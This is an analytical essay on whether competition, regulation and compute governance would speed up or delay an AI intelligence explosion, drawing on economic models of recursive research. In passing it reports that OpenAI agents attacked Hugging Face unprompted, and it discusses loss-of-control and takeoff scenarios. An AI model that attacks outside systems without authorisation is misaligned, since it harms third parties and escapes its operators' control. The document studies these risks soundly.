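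Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, anticipated this kind of argument in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes his reply that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that economic and military dominance was at stake. In the formula, $A - B$ would rise along with $c$, and if both doubled, the game would stay the same. Evidence that AI is dangerous therefore favours restraint only if it raises the expected harm more than the expected gain from speeding up.

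The post also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can build a nuclear weapon without using it. If a superintelligence acts as soon as someone creates it, the loser has no chance to retaliate. Ash concluded that an agreement could work only if each side put the chance of doom well above 50%.

The philosophy teacher replied that the threshold depends on how bad doom would be compared with how good winning would be. If nobody builds, the payoff is 0. A side that builds alone gains $W$ if it keeps control of its AI and loses $D$ if it doesn't. It prefers the agreement when the chance of losing control is greater than

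$$\frac{W}{W + D}$$

If doom is as bad as winning is good, this is 50%, as Ash thought. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10%, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%. But one reader pointed out that a leader who hoped superintelligence would save them from dying of old age might value winning very highly. The calculation uses each decision-maker's own values, which may differ from the public's.

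Profits earned before AGI arrives can also break an agreement that would otherwise hold. Abraham and colleagues analyse a version in which each developer keeps to one strategy until AGI appears. With a shared harm of 3 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, a developer would speed up for an extra profit of just over 0.11 per round. This small profit is enough because the developer collects it for nine rounds on average and suffers the harm only once. The result supports Kurzweil's view that economic pressure is hard to resist, even among developers who believe the danger is real.

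The two states in a race may also have different incentives. Roussel and colleagues find that, under some conditions, the leading state does best to pause, because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the state behind does best to race and overtake it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, although two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

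### When arriving second costs little

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander disputed the assumption that winning a technology race brings a large prize. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his lead didn't especially advantage America, and every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers also made their pioneers rich without changing the balance of power for long. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, where a country that falls behind still has aircraft, but slightly worse ones.

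If this is right, $B$ is close to $A$ and there is much less reason to race. The race argument is also hard to combine with Hanson's view that advances spread quickly, because the faster rivals can copy the leader, the less they lose by coming second. But Alexander's examples are more reassuring about countries than about companies. Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates all got rich, and a company may race for profits even if its country has little to gain.

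The obvious reply is that being first matters most in a singularity. Alexander agreed that there would be a real race in a "hard takeoff", where AI improves itself so fast that a country six months behind could wake up facing a rival with fusion power and starships. But he thought nobody could keep control of an AI that changed so much overnight, so getting there first would probably be a disaster for the winner too. Even if the AI stayed under control, he expected so much abundance that it would matter far less who was in charge, but few governments would risk their survival on that expectation.

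His argument does not cover an intelligence explosion that lasts for months. In that case, a lead of a few weeks could be decisive, but the leader might still have time to test each system before building the next. Developers who expect this have the most reason to race, because they can believe both that coming second would be disastrous and that they would stay in control if they won.

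## The case that binding rules for all developers could delay it

Most supporters of binding limits on AI accept that competition pushes developers to go faster. They reason that a developer that slows down alone mainly loses ground to its rivals, while a rule that slows everyone leaves their order roughly unchanged. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone postpones its next model by six weeks, its lead shrinks to less than three weeks. If both have to wait six weeks, it stays two months ahead, and everyone else gets six more weeks to prepare.

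These figures are fairly realistic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* quotes Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team in 2026, as saying that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because less conscientious companies will take their place if they stop, and they may help cause enormous harm if they continue. A rule that also bound those less conscientious companies would make stopping less futile.

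Not every developer would welcome such a rule. It would preserve the current order, which suits the leader better than a company that expected to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues found something similar for states. This is one reason supporters want a law and not just an agreement.

### Inputs that governments can see

Training the most capable models takes equipment that very few organisations have, so governments may not have to police everyone, as Max More feared they would. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues gave the fullest version of this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and send abroad unnoticed. Compute is easier to govern for four reasons.

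- *Governments can detect it.* Frontier training takes many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.
- *Sellers can withhold it.* Chips are physical goods, and a company that can't buy them can't download them instead.
- *Regulators can measure it.* They can count chips and estimate how many calculations those chips perform.
- *Few companies produce it.* TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

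OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) relied on the same argument when it proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. OpenAI wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making such an authority workable.

Regulators could have only a few developers to watch. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. The framework would cover only developers that train a model with more than $10^{25}$ calculations and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Reaching $10^{25}$ calculations would be hard for a hidden group of enthusiasts, because it would take about a month on 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

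The argument is weaker once developers have the chips. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would run on existing hardware, so restricting new chip sales might come too late. To pause particular research workloads, as Chan and colleagues suggest, inspectors would have to know what a data centre was computing.

Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold eventually misses dangerous models. Anthropic proposes reviewing its thresholds at least once a year and eventually basing them on capabilities. But regulators can measure a model's capabilities only after it has been trained, whereas they can check a planned training run's compute beforehand. Controlling compute therefore looks more likely to delay an explosion by some years than to prevent one forever.

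### From inspection to prohibition

As a first step, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring developers to report standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Developers use new systems internally before releasing them, and existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify which figures to report. Governments could also place outside auditors or supervisors inside some companies, as American regulators do in nuclear power and banking.

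Governments would also prepare powers to slow automated research, and would use these powers as they learned more about its benefits and risks. They would have to prepare early because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. Chan and colleagues don't specify what should trigger the powers, so whoever is in office would have to make the hardest decision, which is when to use them.

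Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass regulators' tests before anyone may fly them. Independent testers would check each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Blocking releases might make products much safer, but it would do little to delay an intelligence explosion, which could happen inside a company without any release.

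The next month, staff of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models because AI was contributing more and more to its own development, and because in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, common limits among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian ones if possible. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals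 their developers intend.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law. The first three cover risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the other two, which would directly restrict the pace of AI development. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no values for these thresholds.

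Unlike the June plan, this one covers training and internal use, the parts of the feedback loop that matter most for an intelligence explosion. Amodei wants federal law to impose it because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

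Hours later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wanted shared standards so that cautious developers wouldn't fall behind.

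Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. These omissions matter because, in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer still gains by breaking a shared standard that nobody enforces. OpenAI's 2023 proposal included an authority with powers to inspect and restrict. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman acknowledged the new proposal was "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

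Other proposals rely on agreements between countries. Chan and colleagues cite *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, on how to verify agreements that limit the pace of AI and how to deter a country or company from scaling up automated research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, would go much further. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely. Members would track chips, limit the size of training runs and forbid some kinds of research. The research ban is meant to stop better algorithms from weakening the compute limits, but research is much harder to observe than a data centre. MIRI concedes that the political will for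 such a treaty does not yet exist.

In the US Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

People who want a halt think the companies' proposals are far too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to about 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After Anthropic said in November that it would experiment with a 14-day waiting period of its own, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period four to six times as long as those 14 days, which an agency could extend, but he doesn't propose a halt.

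### The companies that ask for rules

Anthropic and OpenAI may benefit from the rules they propose. Amodei published his November essay eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A law could impose on Anthropic's rivals the safety costs that Anthropic has already chosen to bear.

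Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made much the same argument about regulatory capture as Knapp, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic's thresholds partly answer this objection, since most start-ups would never reach them. The objection is stronger for a company about to become a serious rival. Once it crossed the thresholds, it would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, just when it was trying to catch up with companies that had already adjusted to these requirements. The waiting period might have the opposite effect. If it applied only to models much more capable than any before them, it would hold back the leader while its rivals caught up, which a leader seeking protection wouldn't want.

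Self-interest is a bigger concern when companies set the limits among themselves. Știrile ProTV notes that Amodei's September plan might need exemptions from antitrust law so that American developers could agree on safety standards. Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on how fast to improve their products. If a legislature set the pace, companies wouldn't need to negotiate it with each other, though they would still lobby over the details.

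None of this shows that the case for binding rules is wrong. MIRI, which sells no AI models, wants much stricter limits than either company does. But the companies' interests are a good reason for independent experts to choose the tests and thresholds.

### A power to halt research

Le Pogam also called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Chan and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that a government could use such powers to protect a favoured company.

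The complaint isn't entirely fair to Amodei, whose June essay includes a section on how governments might use AI to entrench their power. He also proposed limiting the regulator to the four named risks and called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing, so officials wouldn't have to produce all the evidence themselves.

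These protections would be harder to apply to the broader powers he proposed in November. Customers and journalists notice when a regulator blocks a public release, but if it halts a secret training run, most of the evidence will be confidential and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the decision was fair. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants regulators to follow clear procedures when they halt training or internal use. These would help only if someone independent could see the evidence and overrule the regulator.

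Leaving governments without this power is also risky. A company or state that went through an intelligence explosion unchecked might become too powerful for courts, legislatures or rivals to restrain. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI tools that help their branches check one another, so that the executive isn't the only branch able to keep up. But a law that restrained only companies would not restrain a government's own secret project.

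### What delay would cost

The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that rules would ruin the industry, but it doesn't show that delay would do little harm. Rules would have to slow developers at least somewhat to delay an intelligence explosion.

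A delay would harm some people who are ill now. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring cures years or decades sooner.

A rough calculation shows how much safety would have to improve to justify this cost. Suppose powerful AI would eventually prevent 15 million deaths a year, about a quarter of the current world total. Delaying it by a year would then cost 15 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost more than 8 billion, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than

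$$\frac{15\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.2\%$$

that is, by about 0.2 percentage points. This counts only people alive today and treats every death as equally bad. It also takes for granted that a year's delay would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely, or that developers would waste the extra year, could accept the calculation and still oppose the delay.

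Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks current models provide "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so a year spent studying them would be much more useful.

Some benefits would not have to wait. Doctors and scientists could continue to use existing models, and both MIRI's draft treaty and OpenAI's 2023 proposal would leave less capable AI largely unrestricted. Amodei also wants faster approval for new medicines, which typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European regulatory systems. Cutting a year from that process would offset a year's delay in the AI that designed a drug. But governments could also speed up approvals without delaying AI, and patients would then get the drug a year earlier.

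## Whether AI research would accelerate by itself if nothing held it back

The arguments about competition and law mostly assume that AI research would speed itself up if people let it. If it would stall anyway, regulation and markets have little to prevent. If it would accelerate only slightly, a weak constraint might keep the pace steady, but the same constraint would not stop a strong acceleration. Economists have tried to find out which outcome is most likely with a model they developed for research in general.

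### When progress feeds on itself

Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, for instance how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let $L$ be the amount of research labour. In a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the growth rate of $A$ is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, so a larger $\beta$ means that a team of fixed size slows down sooner as the software improves. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help. It is below 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work.

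While people do the research, $L$ depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, $L$ depends on the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L = kA$ for some constant $k$. Putting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and research accelerates. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if they are equal, it stays constant. The returns to research effort are $r = \lambda/\beta$, so research accelerates when $r > 1$.

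Roughly, $r$ is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. If $r$ is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.8 times better, which supplies 2.8 times as many AI researchers, more than enough to double the effort again. Benthall's case, in which the difficulty of improvement rises in step with intelligence, corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, so $r$ is only 0.5, which is why he found no explosion.

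### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated $r$ for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers, and compared its growth with estimates of how fast software had become more efficient. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1, but the intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1.

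The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models use residual connections, for example, which owe much to computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. The measure of progress is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field. Progress in chess programs is easier to measure because their ratings go back many years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which compares published estimates, lists Erdil and colleagues' estimate of $r$ for chess as 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Chess is a small field and may be a bad guide to language models, but it is one of the better-measured cases, and a central estimate below 1 is some evidence against an explosion.

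The estimates for modern AI may also be too high. They come from years in which compute grew very fast, and some software advances, such as the transformer, help only when compute is plentiful. With a fixed stock of chips, the same researchers might have achieved less.

Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if the estimates were right. Averaged over the three fields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They start from an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would then take

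$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17\ \text{months}$$

By then research would be going more than ten times as fast as it is today, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The figure of a year and a half is less reliable than the estimate of $r$ behind it. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hoped that the ratio of the two exponents would be more reliable than either exponent alone, but the timing depends on the difference between them. If both were half as large, $r$ would be the same, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17. The original exponents also imply infinitely good software after about 19 months, so the model must break down at some point, as Chan and colleagues accept.

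### Compute for experiments

The calculation also ignores the fact that AI researchers, human or artificial, need compute to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes about two-thirds of a leading company's research budget. In the simplest model that includes it, research output is proportional to

$$K^{2/3}L^{1/3}$$

where $K$ is compute for experiments. If $K$ stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 26%. This divides the effective value of $r$ by three, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates drop below 1. Someone who quotes their 1.2 to 1.9 as evidence for an explosion therefore has to explain why compute would matter less than its share of the budget suggests.

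One possible explanation is that researchers can use less compute by designing better experiments or choosing more carefully which ones to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. In their main model the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute need not stop an explosion. Their alternative model allows for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models. In that model labour can hardly replace compute at all, so extra AI researchers would mostly be left waiting for chips.

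The two results differ so much because nobody knows how well small experiments predict what will work in a large model. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and better methods might let them extrapolate more. More efficient algorithms alone don't solve the problem. They reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they also make the largest training runs more powerful in the same proportion, so the experiment remains just as small in comparison. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on what companies spend on research compute and wages.

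Between these extremes, a shortage of compute might cap the acceleration without preventing it. A post with almost the same title, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could raise the pace of software progress only about 30 times. With equal weights on labour and compute, the cap is

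$$2^{-1/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is a negative number that gets further from zero as labour becomes a worse substitute for compute. A $\rho$ of −0.2 gives 32, and a $\rho$ of −0.4 gives about 6. That is a huge difference to rest on a parameter that economists can't yet measure. But even the lower cap would fit six years of progress into one, and at 30 times today's pace a decade of progress would take four months. A bottleneck can rule out infinite growth and still leave room for an intelligence explosion.

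If compute turns out to be the bottleneck, governments would have more power over the pace of research, because chips are the input they can most easily restrict.

### Tasks that AI can't yet do

The condition $r > 1$ applies after AI has taken over every research task. Before then, the remaining human tasks may delay everything else. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models research on software and hardware together. In that model, an explosion can occur even if some tasks resist automation, provided AI takes over the others fast enough. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

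Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, tried to estimate whether automation is fast enough. He objected that, in the standard model, a large number of weak researchers can do the work of one brilliant one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separated *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

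An explosion needs both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks sooner, but the tasks that people do still hold up progress. If only capability improves, companies have to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks. The returns to research effort have to exceed 1 for each kind of progress separately.

Tadepalli estimated the returns on efficiency by dividing its recent growth (0.92 a year, on a logarithmic scale) by the growth in research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. For capability he used METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task would take a person if AI can complete it in half of attempts. He assumed that the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as METR's tasks, which would mean that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. His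 estimate for capability is 3.45, which suggests that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs over the ranges that published evidence allows. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are partly a matter of judgement. The result depends heavily on the growth rate of efficiency, which is poorly known. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The efficiency measure that best fits his model is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of science questions. It grew by 1.17 a year, and using it alone would raise his 1.07 to 1.36. He averaged it with three other measures because it comes from a small set of open-weight models over a short period.

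The capability estimate may be too optimistic, even though it appears to leave a comfortable margin. METR's tasks are software and research work with measured completion times, and deciding which line of research to pursue for the next year may be quite unlike any of them. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. Including it could only make an explosion harder to reach, and his efficiency estimate has almost no margin.

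### The time each generation takes

AI systems that do research may work very fast, but they still have to wait for training runs, which can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term "generation time" for how long one pass through the feedback loop takes. The usual equations ignore generation time because they treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system can't help build its successor until it has been built itself.

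Ord asked what a mathematical singularity, in which capability becomes infinite at a definite date, would require. Capability must keep growing without limit from one generation to the next, and the generations must shorten so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all finish within four years. But if no generation can take less than, say, a week, only finitely many fit before any given date, so capability stays finite however large the improvement in each generation.

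Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, and expects an explosion to pass through several phases. At first, progress is exponential at the speed of human research. It accelerates as AI shortens each generation. When the generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than at first, and then levels off as the technology approaches its limits.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about shortening the loop. Better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so developers might keep making them quicker. Developers can also improve a trained model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go. Ord expects both methods to stop saving time eventually.

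Ord's argument is a good one against infinite growth in finite time, which hardly anyone expects, but a much weaker one against an explosion in the sense of years of progress in months. If each generation took at least three months and doubled the quality of the software, quality could still rise sixteenfold in a year, compared with about sixfold if it doubled every 4.5 months. Ord stresses that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers.

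Ord also shows why it would be hard to recognise an explosion while it was happening. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on the loop's behaviour over its whole course, and a period of accelerating progress shows only part of that. If an AI system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but continuing that pattern would never produce a singularity. He suggests that governments could require developers to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop was getting shorter.

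### Data and physical experiments

Developers have trained their models largely on text from the internet, but the supply of that text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. They have found a partial substitute in mathematics and programming, where a model attempts many problems, a computer checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. Much of AI research suits this method because an AI system can change some code, run it and measure the result.

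Fewer results can be checked quickly in biology and engineering. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but every agent waited equally long for each test result. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were as slow as physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when tests ran at digital speed.

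Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, assumed that intelligence can't shorten a test, so the simulation isn't evidence for it. It does illustrate how little intelligence helps when most of the time is spent waiting for tests. He accepts that the delay is much smaller in purely digital fields, so his result, like Kelly's criticism of "thinkism", is a better reason to expect slow progress in medicine than in AI research.

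### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that a long period of accelerating growth in intelligence would be extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence, which he did not find in the arguments of Good, Chalmers or Bostrom. He gave reasons to expect growth to slow instead. Good ideas become harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and physical limits eventually stop any kind of growth. He also argued that intelligence tends to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess, for instance, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear increases in playing strength.

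The first of these reasons is true but isn't decisive, because $r$ already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Effort therefore doubled a little over four times while chip density doubled about twenty times, so each doubling of effort produced nearly five doublings of density. Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment as well as people, so the returns to labour alone would be lower, but the example hardly supports the claim that diminishing returns always prevent acceleration.

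The chess argument depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord points out that the usual chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. Progress that looks linear in ratings therefore looks exponential in odds. Nobody has shown which scale corresponds to intelligence, so Thorstad can't use the straight line as evidence of slow growth, and believers in an explosion can't use the exponential curve as evidence for one.

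Prolonged acceleration also has some precedent. The economist Michael Kremer found that the growth rate of the human population increased over most of the past million years, roughly in proportion to the population. A larger population produced more ideas, and the resulting technology supported more people. That loop ran far more slowly than the one people fear from AI, but it suggests that Thorstad set the burden of proof somewhat too high.

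Thorstad's point about physical limits is correct, and Chan and colleagues agree that $r$ must eventually drop below 1. Neither side knows how far away the limits are. If AI stops improving when it is twice as good as now, there will be no explosion, but a limit a million times higher would come too late to prevent one. Thorstad's best argument seems to be the bottlenecks, especially the need for compute.

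His case is convincing against anyone who is sure that an explosion will happen, but less so as a reason to ignore the possibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on estimates by Erdil and colleagues and similarly concludes that it is plausible but unproven that returns are high enough for an explosion, and it recommends preparing for one. It also cites a survey published in 2024 in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI reaching a high human level.

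### How strong the feedback is today

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop could already sustain itself. By this they mean that AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies hired nobody and bought no more chips. Their condition is

$$\varepsilon_{1} + \varepsilon_{2}\,\varepsilon_{3} > 1$$

The first term, $\varepsilon_1$, is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, which on its own is too weak to cause acceleration. $\varepsilon_2$ measures how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve, and $\varepsilon_3$ measures how much the search for algorithms speeds up when AI becomes more capable. Because these two terms are multiplied together, a small value of either can break the loop. If researchers are short of compute, $\varepsilon_3$ is small and even large gains in AI capability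 contribute little to the search. $\varepsilon_2$ is small if new algorithms stop making AI more capable, however productive the researchers are.

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. They calculate that AI research would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the index made it at least 15% more productive. They estimate from AI companies' reports of their engineers' productivity that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by about 2.4, less than the factor of 4 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

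Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The true figure may be below 9%, because engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them and faster programming doesn't always mean faster research. But the gain per point has been increasing, and Cunningham and colleagues think it could pass the threshold soon. Better data would help, particularly figures only the companies have on how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI.

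When the gain is below the threshold, progress can keep accelerating only if companies keep adding people and compute, which investors or governments could refuse to provide. Above the threshold, progress could keep accelerating on the chips companies already own.

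## Whether rivalry between developers speeds up or slows down AI progress

As long as AI research can't accelerate on its own, its pace depends on how much companies spend on it. Competition gives them a reason to spend more, because a company that falls behind loses customers. It can also leave them with less to spend, because rivals take some of the profits that would have paid for research. Economists studied this trade-off decades before anyone applied it to AI, mostly by modelling patent races.

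### More firms, earlier invention

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined $n$ identical firms trying to make the same invention. Each pays for its research at the start, and the more it spends, the likelier it is to succeed in any given year. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. If each firm succeeds at an average rate of $h$ per year, the expected wait for the first success is

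$$\frac{1}{n\,h}$$

With more rivals, each firm has a smaller chance of winning, so it spends less and its rate of success, $h$, falls. But $h$ falls more slowly than the number of firms, $n$, rises, so the invention still arrives sooner. Suppose two firms each have a rate of 0.25 per year, so either would need four years on average if it worked alone. With both working, the expected wait is two years. If two more firms join and each of the four cuts its spending until its rate is 0.21, the expected wait falls to about 14 months.

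Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption by having firms pay for research as they go and stop when one of them wins. Each firm then spends more when it has more rivals, because a slow firm is more likely to lose, and a firm that loses has no further research to pay for. In this model, extra rivals bring the invention forward both by adding projects and by making each project faster.

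AI companies have both kinds of cost, since they pay for data centres in advance and for salaries and electricity as they go. A company that loses the race to build one model can still use its data centres to train the next one or serve customers, so Lee and Wilde's version seems to fit AI somewhat better.

In both models, a firm can buy more research whenever it wants. If chips are scarce, a new AI company gets some of its chips by outbidding the others, so total research grows by less than in the models. Four companies that each own a quarter of the chips and keep their results secret might even progress more slowly than one company that owns them all, because they would repeat many of each other's experiments. Loury found that rivals duplicate so much work that each spends more than is best for society.

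The patent models also leave out the advantage of an early start. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that a firm's past research has no effect on its present chances in either model, so no firm can ever pull ahead. If past research does count, a follower with no way to jump ahead may give up even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, and the leader can then slow its own research.

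When an AI model helps build its successor, past research counts for more, so a company with a large enough lead might discourage its rivals and then have less reason to hurry. However, a follower that can train on the leader's outputs can catch up cheaply. I expect rivalry to speed up progress most when developers are close together, which is how Amodei describes the American companies.
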